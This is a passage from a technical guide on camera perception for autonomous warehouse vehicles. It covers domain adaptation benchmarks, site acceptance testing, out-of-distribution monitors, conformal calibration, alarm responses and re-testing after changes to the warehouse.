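| MultiviewX → Wildtrack | simulated to real | 70.0 | 85.4 | 91.3 |
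| Wildtrack → MultiviewX | real to simulated | 35.7 | 82.2 | 90.8 |
| Wildtrack, cameras 2, 4, 5, 6 → 1, 3, 5, 7 | cameras, same real place | 75.0 | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Wildtrack, cameras 1, 3, 5, 7 → 2, 4, 5, 6 | cameras, same real place | 71.6 | 81.2 | 86.9 |
| MultiviewX, cameras 1, 2, 6 → 3, 4, 5 | cameras, same simulated place | 54.0 | 63.9 | 74.9 |
| GMVD, first set of cameras → MultiviewX | simulated place and cameras | 70.1 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
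| GMVD, second set of cameras → MultiviewX | simulated place and cameras | 66.3 | 88.4 | 90.8 |

In the first row, the adapted detector misses about 11 people out of 100 instead of 20, and reports about 3 false detections instead of 10. This is a large gain for a method that needs no labels from the new place. But Wildtrack is the only real dataset, so none of the seven benchmarks tests a move from one real place to another. The two that stay within Wildtrack are the closest to a change of cameras in a working building, and they showed gains of 4.2 and 9.6 points. Wildtrack's cameras viewed a crowd from the side at a height of about 2 m, whereas those at Volvo look down from about 8 m.

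How quickly the teacher updated also mattered. On the first benchmark, without altered images for the student, α = 0.99 raised the score from 70.0 to 79.7. With α = 0.9, the teacher followed the student too closely and the score did not improve. With a teacher that never changed, the score reached 77.2.

#### The threshold problem

MVUDA's main improvement addresses a problem with low thresholds for pseudo-labels. The network scores every cell of the floor plan, and one person usually produces a small hill of high scores. Conventional software takes the highest cell, deletes its neighbours within a fixed distance and repeats. If the threshold is low, cells on the slopes of a wide hill can be counted as extra people. MVUDA accepts only cells that score highest in their neighbourhood, so each hill counts as one person. On the real-to-simulated benchmark, again without altered images, this raised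 the best result from 48.1 to 73.2.

The threshold still mattered. On that benchmark, the score was 73.2 with a threshold of 0.2 and 43.5 with 0.4. Brorsson and colleagues chose the values by experiment on the benchmarks. For the final scores, they also tried every detection threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and reported the best result. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it requires labelled test images. A new site starts without any, so it could choose a poor threshold. The unadapted detector in the first row of the table scores 70.0 at a threshold of 0.4 but only 42.9 at 0.3.

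Brorsson had planned to finish by applying both methods in the original Volvo plant, to find out whether the improvements carry over to daily operation. In the September 2025 thesis, Brorsson writes that this phase "has not yet been executed".

### Making the new site look like the old one

In an experiment rather than a production system, Amazon tried to avoid adaptation by training networks in a laboratory and using them unchanged in a working warehouse (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*). Fixed cameras inspected goods lifts rather than vehicles, to detect damaged forks from the spacing of their tines.

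To keep the images similar, the researchers controlled the camera position and the moment of capture. They compared several positions in the laboratory and chose a frontal view from a tripod, which showed only one fork at a time, with the wall of the lift behind it. The software monitored a small area of the image and took a picture when a passing fork changed that area, so every fork appeared in roughly the same place.

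Three networks, each trained on 5,866 laboratory images, did about equally well on laboratory test images. They then processed 1,089 images from a warehouse called Facility B.

| Network | Laboratory score for finding the tines | Correct verdicts at Facility B | False alarms at Facility B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3 | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1 | 93.4% | 6.6% |

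The laboratory scores differ by just over one point, so nobody could have predicted this collapse from them. Part of it may come from the rule applied after the network, which checks the spacing of the detected tines. A single misplaced bounding box can therefore make an intact fork look damaged.

Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's success to its transformer design, since the other two networks are convolutional. This fits other research they cite, but the three networks also differ in other ways, and results from one warehouse are weak evidence for a general rule. A simpler conclusion for a buyer is to try several networks on images from the new site before choosing one.

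The table also doesn't show how often the networks would miss a damaged fork, which is the more important kind of error. In each row, the correct verdicts and the false alarms add up to 100%, which suggests that all the forks in the test were sound. If so, a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

Liu and colleagues propose to reduce the false alarms with an ensemble, which would combine several predictions and count a fork as damaged only after two alarms. They calculate that this would cut false alarms from 6.6% to zero, but they have not tested it because the software cannot yet tell one fork from another. The calculation is too optimistic. Each fork received about 54 predictions, of which about four were false alarms. If these fall at random, about 92% of sound forks would collect two or more. Requiring two alarms in a row would be stricter, but if something about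 a particular fork causes the error, the same error is likely in the second image.

Differences between the buildings also caused problems. One of the two lifts at Facility B resembled the laboratory's, but the other's lowest fork position was 1 m above the floor, outside the tripod camera's view. Maintenance work above the lift could also have damaged a camera on the floor. The team moved the camera near the security cameras, but each image from there showed two forks, so they had to write extra software to separate them.

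At Facility A, wiring blocked the floor-level camera position. Fisheye cameras mounted on the wiring did not show the far parts of the fork, and the background there varied so much that Liu and colleagues estimated they would need more than 100,000 training images. They report no detection results from that site.

A moving vehicle can't keep its background constant, but a fleet operator can specify the same camera, lens, height and tilt for every site, and have the vehicle photograph each pallet from the same distance before lifting it. It also makes sense to inspect the roof before buying the software for a ceiling system.

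### Accepting a model at the new site

Whichever approach the supplier has used, the buyer needs a test with local images that played no part in training:

1. **Compare the ranges.** The supplier states the camera heights, angles, lenses, light levels and object types in the training data. The buyer marks everything at the new site that falls outside them and plans extra tests for it.
2. **Record images on ordinary shifts**, with the final camera in its final position. Split them by place and day. At ten images a second, neighbouring images are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test. The supplier could get aisles 1 to 8 from the first week, while the buyer keeps aisles 9 to 12 from the second.
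3. **Keep the test images away from the supplier, even without labels.** Self-training can use unlabelled images, so the model could adapt to the test itself.
4. **Have people label the test images without the model's boxes on the screen.** Otherwise they may accept its mistakes.
5. **Fix the model version, the thresholds and the camera settings before the test.** The supplier can choose them with a small labelled set from its own share of the images.
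6. **Agree on limits in advance** for each important condition, such as people by the dock door or half-hidden pallets. The number of images needed depends on how strict the limits are.
7. **Run the old and the adapted model on the same images**, and list what the adapted one gains and loses. Suppose that the test contains 600 people. The old model finds 540 and the adapted one 564, which looks like a clear improvement. The list shows 36 people gained and 12 lost, and ten of the 12 wear grey coats. If the test has only 15 people in grey coats and the old model found 11 of them, the adapted model finds one. Self-training has probably reinforced a mistake, and the model should not pass.
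8. **Repeat the obstacle trials with a moving vehicle.** A small loss in an image score can go with a large rise in collisions, as it did in the simulated rooms.

If the model fails and the supplier uses the images it failed on to improve it, those images become training data, so the buyer has to record and label new ones for the next test.

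## Detecting unfamiliar images while the vehicle is driving

A vehicle that has passed its acceptance test will still meet scenes that nobody photographed in advance. Some vehicles therefore run a *monitor*, software that flags images the perception network may get wrong, so that the vehicle can slow down or stop. Most monitors look for errors indirectly, using out-of-distribution (OOD) detection to flag unfamiliar images whether or not the network misreads them.

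Suppose a vehicle takes 1,000 images. Fifty are unfamiliar, and the network misreads 10 of them. The other 950 are familiar, and it misreads 19. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags all 50 unfamiliar images, including 40 that the network read correctly, and catches 10 of the 29 errors. Hodge and colleagues attribute errors on familiar images to gaps in the model, where the training data covered the situation but the network did not learn it. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches rather than how many unfamiliar images it detects.

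### Confidence and disagreement

The cheapest monitor uses scores that the network produces anyway. For each class k, the last layer outputs a number zₖ, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ)/Σ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest class probability falls below a threshold. It can also use the entropy, −Σ pₖ·ln pₖ, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes.

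This can catch a half-hidden person whose scores for two classes are close together. But suppose the network processes an image of a stepladder and outputs 2 for "person", 1 for "pallet" and 6 for "forklift". The formula gives "forklift" a probability of 98%, because it only compares the listed classes with each other. If a detector draws no box around the stepladder, the monitor has no score to check.

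A developer can also train several networks and measure how much their scores differ. If three networks score a possible person at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33, which is large enough to justify an alarm. If they score a kneeling person at 0.05, 0.04 and 0.06, the scores barely differ, so the monitor can't detect that all three networks missed the person. Running three networks also takes about three times as much computation as running one.

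### Distance from the training images

The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. A developer can run all the training images through the network and record the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix S, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new image with features f is

d(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ))

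If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation before combining them. If two features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, an image that is off by 10 in the first has a distance of 1, which is quite ordinary. An image that is off by 5 in the second has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, even though its Euclidean distance is smaller. The matrix also exposes odd combinations, such as one feature rising while another falls when the two always rose together in training.

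Images of aisles, docks and charging stations form several clusters, so a single mean may lie in the empty space between them. A Gaussian mixture model fits several clusters. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the training features into a standard bell-shaped distribution, from which the software can calculate how common a new image's features are. For a robot that reaches for a door handle, *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses a simpler rule that flags an image if even the most similar normal image is further away than a set threshold.

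These methods tend to catch changes in lighting, because those often alter many features at once. They tend to miss a strap on the floor, for the same reason as the embedding method for traffic. They also tend to miss a row of pallets that has moved 30 cm, because it still looks familiar.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. A developer trains it on normal images only, so it should rebuild unusual ones badly. With n pixels xᵢ and their rebuilt values x̂ᵢ, the error is

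E = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Averaging the error over the whole image makes small obstacles hard to detect. In an image of 64 × 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, an obstacle that covers 20 pixels and is reconstructed with an error of 0.5 in each adds 20 × 0.25/4,096 = 0.0012 to the mean squared error. A harmless error of 0.05 in every pixel adds 0.0025, about twice as much. Calculating the error separately for small patches helps. An overexposed image can also go undetected, because a plain white area is easy to reconstruct.

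In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021), Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues tested autoencoders at different scales on more than 200,000 labelled frames from robots. *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2022) describes recordings from a simulated drone in a tunnel, a real drone in a factory and a wheeled robot in university corridors. Its experiments shrink every image to 64 × 64 pixels, so a fork tip 10 pixels tall in an image 640 pixels high would end up one pixel tall.

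### Image quality and a second sensor

Image-quality checks don't need training images of the building. The software can count saturated pixels, measure average brightness, or measure sharpness from the differences between neighbouring pixels. These checks catch glare, darkness and a fogged lens, but they miss an unfamiliar object, such as a ladder, when the image is sharp and well lit. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025) proposes an image-quality model to prevent missed obstacles in bad weather, with farm machinery as one application.

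A vehicle can also compare its camera with a sensor that measures distance in another way. If the segmentation network labels a patch of floor as free and a lidar measures a surface 30 cm above it, at least one of them is wrong. This comparison can catch mistakes that the network makes with high confidence, because it doesn't depend on the network's own scores. It works only where the sensors' fields of view overlap, so a flat laser beam cannot check the camera on raised forks.

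When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is at fault. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one, provided that the sensors don't fail together. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) formalises this reasoning for perception systems such as those of self-driving cars. Its software records the available checks in a diagnostic graph and infers from the results which faults are present. The paper also works out the limits on which faults such checks can identify.

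Checking the visual SLAM position against a floor code can also reveal layout changes. A laser-based position is a weaker check if it relies on the same pallets, because moving them causes the same kind of error in both positions.

The table lists what to expect from how each monitor works.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar obstacle | Changed light | Moved stock or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | catches some half-hidden objects; misses confident errors and missing boxes | catches some unclear images | misses it |
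| Disagreement between models | catches some; misses shared errors | catches some; misses shared errors | mostly misses it |
| Feature distance | catches large new objects; often misses small ones | often catches it | may catch new racking; misses shifted pallets |
| Reconstruction error | catches large, detailed objects; often misses small ones | catches some; may miss white-out | may catch new racking; misses shifted pallets |
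| Image quality | misses it | catches glare, darkness and blur | misses it |
| Camera against distance sensor | catches it where both have a view and the other sensor gets a return | catches errors if the other sensor is unaffected | catches a position error if the other source uses different landmarks |

### Foundation models on road images

The most thorough of the comparisons, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025), used road images. It took features from four families of *foundation models*, which are large networks already trained on huge and varied image collections, and tested five ways of measuring how well a new image fits the training data, a set of street images called Cityscapes. The unfamiliar images contained unexpected objects or bad weather.

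They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar images it missed. A monitor that flagged 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Monitor | Real objects on the road | Objects added by software | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 88% missed | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| Energy, from the raw scores zₖ | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
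| GradNorm, from activations and gradients | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| CLIP (ResNet50) with a Gaussian mixture | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) with a normalizing flow | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The two monitors that used the network's output scores did little or no better than chance. Grounding DINO did far better than the others, but its network design is newer than the ResNet50 used in the first three rows. CLIP with a ResNet50 is the fairer comparison, and it did worse than GradNorm in fog and rain. How the fit was measured also mattered. With the same Grounding DINO features, a monitor that only compared each image with the average training image missed 82% of the objects added by software.

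Even the best monitor missed 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of real rain images, but at most 8% of real fog and night images.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether a network makes more errors on unfamiliar images. They ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes on street images from India and ranked those images by familiarity. The mean IoU was 43.6 on all the images, 46.9 on the most familiar half, and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. Familiarity therefore helps predict errors, but the network still did badly on the most familiar quarter, and a vehicle can't ignore the other three-quarters of what its camera captures.

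### Camera faults in a press shop

The Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and Audi tested a different approach that checks a whole batch of images at once. In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023) used 6,131 photographs of good and defective parts from a car maker's press shop. They set aside a fifth of the photographs and simulated six camera faults on them: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, underexposure and overexposure.

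A network reduced each image to a shorter list of values. For each value in the list, the software calculated the share of images whose value was below a level z, both in the new batch, F(z), and in the training data, G(z). It then took the largest gap between the two shares across all levels, max |F(z) − G(z)|. It reported a change if a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, after correcting for testing several values at once.

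With the full test set, this caught all six faults. Detection was less reliable with smaller batches. Overexposure was the hardest fault to detect and was still missed in a batch of 500, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 600 images. They give only one result per batch size, so 600 is a rough guide.

At ten images a second, collecting 600 images takes a minute, and a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 90 m in that time. The method could alert a technician to a failing camera, but it is too slow to stop the vehicle before it hits a person. Successive images from a vehicle are also far more alike than photographs of separate parts. If the vehicle waits in front of one rack for a minute, all 600 images are nearly the same, and the method may wrongly detect a change.

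The test also reacts to harmless changes. When Jin and colleagues removed all the defect-free parts from a batch, it detected a change, although the camera was working properly. A vehicle that spends its morning at the dock instead of in the aisles could trigger it in the same way. Jin and colleagues leave distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones to later work.

### A monitor for an object detector

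In their master's thesis *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, written at Chalmers with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) monitored a detector in a driving simulator. They discuss the Mahalanobis distance but chose the Euclidean distance because it is simple and fast. The monitor uses features from the detector's own inner layers, so the vehicle doesn't have to compute a second set. But if these layers respond to a ladder as they do to a lamp post, the detector and the monitor may both be wrong.

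Images from the reference town had distances of about 180 to 200, those from other simulated towns had distances of 220 to 260, and unrelated photographs had distances of 260 to 280. As Chen and Wang added more noise to the images, the distance rose and the overlap between detected and true objects fell. They suggest a threshold of about 240, the middle of the range for the other towns.

The thesis then applies the monitor to noisy images with distances from 235 to 245. Removing the flagged images raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354, where a perfect score is 1. The thesis calls this a 24.6% improvement, which is arithmetically correct, but the detector was practically useless on these images both before and after the removal. A good monitor would have flagged nearly all of them.

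### Tests closer to a warehouse

None of these three experiments involved a warehouse or a moving vehicle outside a simulator. Some other work comes closer, but none of it tests an OOD monitor on camera images from a transport vehicle in a working warehouse.

*Fail-RAG* (Salvi and Hu, 2026) tested failure detection during common warehouse tasks, using fixed robot arms and a mobile manipulator (an arm on a moving base). The software compares an image of the scene with a database of earlier failures, and a vision-language model then describes what went wrong. Across five types of operation, its accuracy in detecting failures was on average 25 percentage points higher than that of off-the-shelf vision-language models. The database helps most with failures that resemble earlier ones, so this is only partly a test of unfamiliar events.

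*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) covers mobile robots from PAL Robotics. Its monitor combines forecasts, reconstruction error and uncertainty, and reached an AUROC of 96%, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. The study leaves camera and lidar data to future work. *Demo Abstract* (2022) used a mobile robot in place of a self-driving car to show that a monitor can run in real time.

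A buyer who is offered a monitor should therefore ask for results from the supplier's own vehicles, with missed errors and false alarms both measured at the same threshold.

### Counting the alarms

At ten frames a second, a vehicle processes 288,000 frames in an eight-hour shift. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 2,880 false alarms, or one every ten seconds on average. At the 5% rate that Keser and colleagues used for their comparison, it would raise 14,400. Their figures are useful for ranking monitors, but a vehicle needs a much stricter threshold, at which the monitor would miss more unfamiliar images.

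Real problems are rare, which makes the alarms hard to take seriously. If the network misreads 100 frames in a shift and the monitor flags 90 of them, along with 2,880 others, only 90 of the 2,970 flags (3%) are justified.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for five flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the chance of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The wait can last up to 0.5 s from the moment an object comes into view, including up to 0.1 s before the first frame. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time, nearly half of the 1.58 m it needs to stop.

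But successive frames show almost the same scene. Suppose the 2,880 false flags all come from a patch of sun below a skylight. The vehicle passes it 60 times a shift, and it appears in 48 frames each time. Every pass then produces at least five flagged frames in a row, so the vehicle still raises 60 false alarms. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, so the supplier should also count alarms per shift.

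### What a calibrated detector guarantees

A monitor warns that a detector may be wrong. Calibration instead measures how wrong a detector tends to be and builds in a margin. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, do this for a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles, using a statistical method called *conformal prediction*:

1. The developer collects N environments, for example 400 furnished rooms, and records where the obstacles really are.
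2. In each room, the detector runs from many viewpoints. The software finds the smallest margin U that, added to every side of every predicted box, makes the boxes cover all the real obstacles from every viewpoint.
3. The software sorts the N margins and picks the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable share of failures.
4. On the robot, the software enlarges every box by this margin.

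With 400 rooms and ε = 0.15, step 3 picks the 341st smallest margin. If the next room comes from the same distribution as the 400, its margin is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chosen margin is large enough with a probability of at least 85%. With a planner that avoids every box, this limits the share of rooms with a collision to 15%. Dixit and colleagues use a slightly higher rank so that the result holds for 99% of the possible sets of calibration rooms.

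#### Why the viewpoints matter

Calibrating the detector changes how the robot drives. This undermines the simpler method of averaging the detector's errors over images taken while driving through the rooms. With larger boxes, the planner steers wider around a chair, so the camera captures the chair from angles that were rare in the calibration data, and the measured errors no longer apply. Dixit and colleagues call this *closed-loop distribution shift*. A warehouse can cause it without changing the detector, for instance by installing a new route planner.

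Taking the worst viewpoint in each room instead of the average gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the route. In practice, the method checks a fixed sample of viewpoints, because nobody can check all of them. It needs a much larger margin, 73 cm compared with 2 cm for the averaged method.

In 100 new simulated rooms with one to five chairs, the robot had no collisions. A real robot dog then used the margin from the simulator in an 8 × 8 m room with four to eight chairs. It was safe in 90% of 30 arrangements, whereas with the averaged method it hit a chair in half of them. Three failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 2% and 27%, so the trial clearly supports using the larger margin but doesn't confirm that the failure rate is within the 15% limit.

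#### From a room with chairs to an aisle

The guarantee requires obstacles to stand still, an assumption that easily fails in a warehouse. To keep the enlarged boxes from blocking everything, the software shrinks the occupied area whenever a new view shows that part of it is free, and never expands it again. If a person then steps into an area already marked as free, the map will still show it as free.

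New environments must also come from the same distribution as the calibration environments. Four hundred recordings of one aisle are not 400 independent environments, and calibrating with chairs gives little evidence of how the system will perform around stretch film. The planner must know the robot's position too, which visual SLAM may get wrong after the layout changes.

The margin takes up a lot of room. In an aisle 3 m wide with a 50 cm deep crate against the rack on each side, margins of 73 cm leave a gap of 3 − 2 × (0.5 + 0.73) = 0.54 m, which is too narrow for most vehicles. A 15% chance of failure per environment is also far too high for a safety function. With a limit of 0.1%, the method needs at least 999 calibration environments to give a finite margin.

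#### Calibrating the alarm itself

Later work has used conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), Boston Dynamics' walking robot Spot reads gauges in an industrial plant. A network predicts what the camera should capture next, and the size of its error indicates how unusual the situation is. Conformal thresholds then sort each case into success, known failure or anomaly.

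The same idea can deal with alarms that come in clusters. A developer records 99 normal drives, notes the highest monitor score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of the 99. A new normal drive then exceeds it with a probability of at most 1%, however similar its frames are to each other. At 60 drives a shift, that averages at most 0.6 drives with a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the new drive is like the 99, and it does not limit how many errors the monitor misses.

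### What the vehicle should do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle's response reduces the risk. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) argues that developers should design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. Its example is a drone that lands, or keeps flying in a restricted mode, when its object detector becomes unreliable. A vehicle in an aisle has four main options.

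**Slowing down** is the mildest response. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 1 m/s², the vehicle stops within 0.28 m instead of the 1.58 m it needs at 1.5 m/s. It also moves only 5 cm between images, so the detector gets three times as many attempts per metre. A false alarm causes little delay, since 30 m of aisle take 60 s instead of 20 s. But if the detector never finds the obstacle, the vehicle still hits it, with a ninth of the energy it would have at 1.5 m/s. In a busy aisle, forklift drivers may try to squeeze past a slow vehicle.

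**Stopping** removes the danger from the vehicle's own movement and is the right choice when no other sensor covers the area ahead, but it blocks the aisle. If each of the 60 false alarms in the skylight example stops the vehicle for 30 s, the vehicle loses half an hour per shift and holds up any traffic behind it. A stop also needs a rule for restarting, because a vehicle that waits for the image to become familiar will wait indefinitely if the cause is a new rack.

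**Switching to another sensor** lets the vehicle keep moving goods. If low sun has spoiled the camera image, for example, the vehicle can continue on its lidar at a speed that suits the lidar's range. This works only for hazards the other sensor can detect, so a vehicle whose camera was its only protection against raised forks has to stop instead. Ferreira and colleagues recommend backup sensors for hardware faults, but not for familiar objects with unusual attributes, such as people in winter clothes. That exception makes sense for a second camera, but not for a laser scanner, which doesn't need to recognise the clothes.

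**Asking a person** helps most with unfamiliar objects, since almost anyone can tell a shadow from a hole. The vehicle has to stop or move slowly while it waits. If six vehicles each raise 60 alarms during an eight-hour shift and each alarm takes a minute to handle, an operator spends six hours of the shift on them. A remote operator relies on the same camera and can't make out a person in an overexposed area either, so someone has to walk over and look.

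It makes sense to match the response to the type of alarm. If the camera and lidar give conflicting results for a patch of floor, the vehicle can treat that patch as occupied. If an image-quality check fails, it can slow down and rely on the lidar. An unusual feature distance doesn't show where in the image the problem is, so a reasonable compromise is to slow down first and ask a person only if the alarm persists. Maintenance staff can deal with a slow change over many batches. The certified safety scanner stays active in all these cases, because a monitor can miss the errors it is meant to catch.

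Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors, because a simple monitor is easier to make reliable. A foundation model with a normalizing flow is not simple, so a buyer who wants to rely on it for safety needs evidence that both the monitor and the detector are reliable. The vehicle's response also needs to be tested. Testers can cover the lens while the vehicle drives towards a dummy, or place an object in its path that the monitor is known to flag, and measure the time from the first bad image to when the vehicle starts to slow.

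## Checking the vehicle again after the warehouse changes

Test results apply to the warehouse as it was during testing. If the warehouse switches from clear to black stretch film in March, the January acceptance report and the monitor's thresholds still cover only clear film. The vehicle runs as before, but there is no evidence that it detects pallets wrapped in black film.

### Operating conditions as a working record

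The operating conditions should be written down so that somebody can compare them with the building on any working day. The American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots have two useful terms for this. ANSI explains that under Part 1, the manufacturer documents a *specified operating environment* in which the vehicle runs at acceptable risk. Part 3 covers the user's responsibilities and adds the *current operating environment*. According to ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), Part 3 emphasises managing changes to both the application and that environment. The user therefore has to notice when the current environment no longer matches the specified one. Part 1 is also meant mainly for workplaces where people have been trained to work around the vehicles, so the arrival of forty untrained agency workers in November is a change even if no racks move.

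ASTM's *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025), the latest edition of the F3218 practice for recording light, provides a template for the physical conditions. It has eight headings: lighting, emissions from external sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, ground surface and boundaries. Boundaries include racking, mesh fences, glass walls, dock edges and floor markings, among them many of a vehicle's landmarks and several things it has trouble detecting.

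Uneven floors also affect a camera's measurements. ASTM classes a floor as flat if it varies by no more than 6 mm over 3 m. If a worn joint lowers the front wheels of a vehicle by 6 mm, and its axles are 1 m apart, the camera tips forward by about a third of a degree. The floor 3 m ahead then appears 18 mm too high, which leaves a smaller margin for noise in a free-floor check.

Each distinct set of conditions needs its own form, whether the conditions differ by time or by place. For example, a dock needs one form for noon in July and another for before dawn in January.

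The eight headings describe the surroundings, so the record needs further lines for packaging, trucks, workwear, camera hardware and software. It also needs to show how good the evidence is for each line. Yoon, Bostelman and Virts (2021), in *Experiments to Test the A-UGV Capabilities Standard*, tried out a draft ASTM guide with four possible entries for a capability: the user has proven it, has only asserted it, has not tested it, or the vehicle does not have it. The distinction between "proven" and "asserted" is worth borrowing, because a supplier's assurance can easily end up in a record as if it were a test result. Part of a record might look like this:

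| Condition | Limits | Status | Changes that void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch film | clear, glossy | proven | any other colour or finish |
| Light at dock 3 | 150 to 20,000 lux, curtain fitted | proven, including low sun | different lamps, curtain removed |
| Trucks in the aisles | forklifts and pallet trucks of the listed models | proven | another model or attachment |
| Workwear | yellow vests; grey padded coats in winter | vests proven, coats asserted by the supplier | another colour or cut |
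| Objects on the floor | nothing lower than 8 cm | lower objects not tested | a new process that leaves straps or boards behind |
| Camera and software | model, lens, height, tilt, version | proven | replacement, knock, update |

When one of the listed changes happens, the line goes back to "not tested" until somebody has repeated the relevant test.

### Matching the test to the change

Three levels of testing are more realistic than repeating the whole acceptance test for every new carton. Repeating it each time would be so expensive that people would stop reporting new cartons.

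The cheapest test is to *replay* stored images through the software and compare the results with the correct labels and with the previous version's results. This suits software updates, because only the software changes. It is useless for the black stretch film, since the stored images show only clear film and the software will pass as it did before. Somebody first has to photograph pallets in the new film, with the vehicle's own camera and in the building's light. Replay can't test a replacement camera either, because the old camera took the images. It also can't show what the camera would have captured if the new software had steered the vehicle differently.

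A *short drive without load* tests the camera, the software and the building together. An empty vehicle drives slowly through a closed-off aisle towards a few of the obstacles from the acceptance test, and stops at marked points so that a technician can measure its position. The test takes perhaps an hour. But an empty vehicle may stop sooner than a full one, and it has no load that could topple or block the camera's view.

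*Full re-acceptance* repeats the original tests for the affected area or function, with loads, at full speed and in the worst light. A site that expects to do this often can set aside a small area for the tests. The NIST test area, for example, has racking with mock pallet loads and floors of concrete, steel and wood, and its staff can rearrange it.

| Change | Minimum test before normal running resumes | Who knows first |
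|---|---|---|
| New film, cartons or pallets | new photographs through the software, then a short drive | purchasing, goods-in |
| Lamps of another type | short drive at the darkest and brightest times | electrician |
| A row of pallets or a single rack moved | short drive with measured stops | shift leader |
| An area re-racked | full re-acceptance of that area, with a new map | project manager |
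| New type of truck | photographs from all sides with forks up and down, then a short drive | whoever hires or buys trucks |
| Camera replaced, moved or knocked | calibration check, then a short drive | maintenance technician |
| Software update or retrained network | replay, then a short drive | supplier |
| Higher speed, heavier loads, different protective fields | full re-acceptance | logistics planner |

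This table assumes that a certified scanner protects people and the camera only helps with navigation. If the camera also protects people from some hazard, such as raised forks, any change that could affect how well it detects that hazard calls for full re-acceptance of that function. If the vehicle fails a test at one level, it is tested at the next level up and stays out of the affected aisle in the meantime.

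The effect of knocking a camera is easy to underestimate because the picture still looks fine. If an on-board camera tilts by 1°, the calculated height of the floor is wrong by 5 cm at a distance of 3 m and by 10 cm at 6 m. For a ceiling camera 8 m up, the same tilt shifts the calculated position of the floor directly below by 14 cm, or nearly three cells of the Volvo map.

### Who has to report a change

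The person who makes a change often has no reason to think of the cameras. A buyer who finds cheaper film compares price and strength, and an electrician choosing lamps compares brightness and power consumption. Asking them to report "changes relevant to perception" will produce few reports, because they can't know which changes are relevant.

It works better to add a plain question to the forms staff already fill in. The purchase order for packaging can include a yes-or-no question on whether the new material differs from the old in colour, gloss or size, and the work order for lamps can include a field for the type number. A "yes" goes to one named person, who keeps the record and chooses the test. Anybody should be able to take a vehicle out of service, but only this person should return it to normal running after a listed change.

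Supplier updates need a separate rule because suppliers may be able to install them remotely overnight. The contract can require the supplier to give notice, list what has changed, and provide a way to restore the previous version.

Drivers who share the aisles may notice a problem first. Brorsson and colleagues report that when researchers questioned eight people who worked closely with the robots at Volvo, truck drivers mentioned unclear behaviour, detection issues and a lack of training. An untrained driver may well notice that a vehicle no longer slows down for his truck, but not know that this is worth reporting or whom to tell.

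### How many trips without a failure are enough

After a change, somebody will suggest running the vehicle for a while to see whether anything goes wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of trips. If each trip fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

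(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

The vehicle therefore needs about 3,000 trips without a failure to show that fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 fails. At 130 trips a day, the maximum at the Volvo plant, that takes 23 days. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 231 days, and below 1 in 100,000 takes more than six years. If one of the 3,000 trips fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 1 in 630 here.

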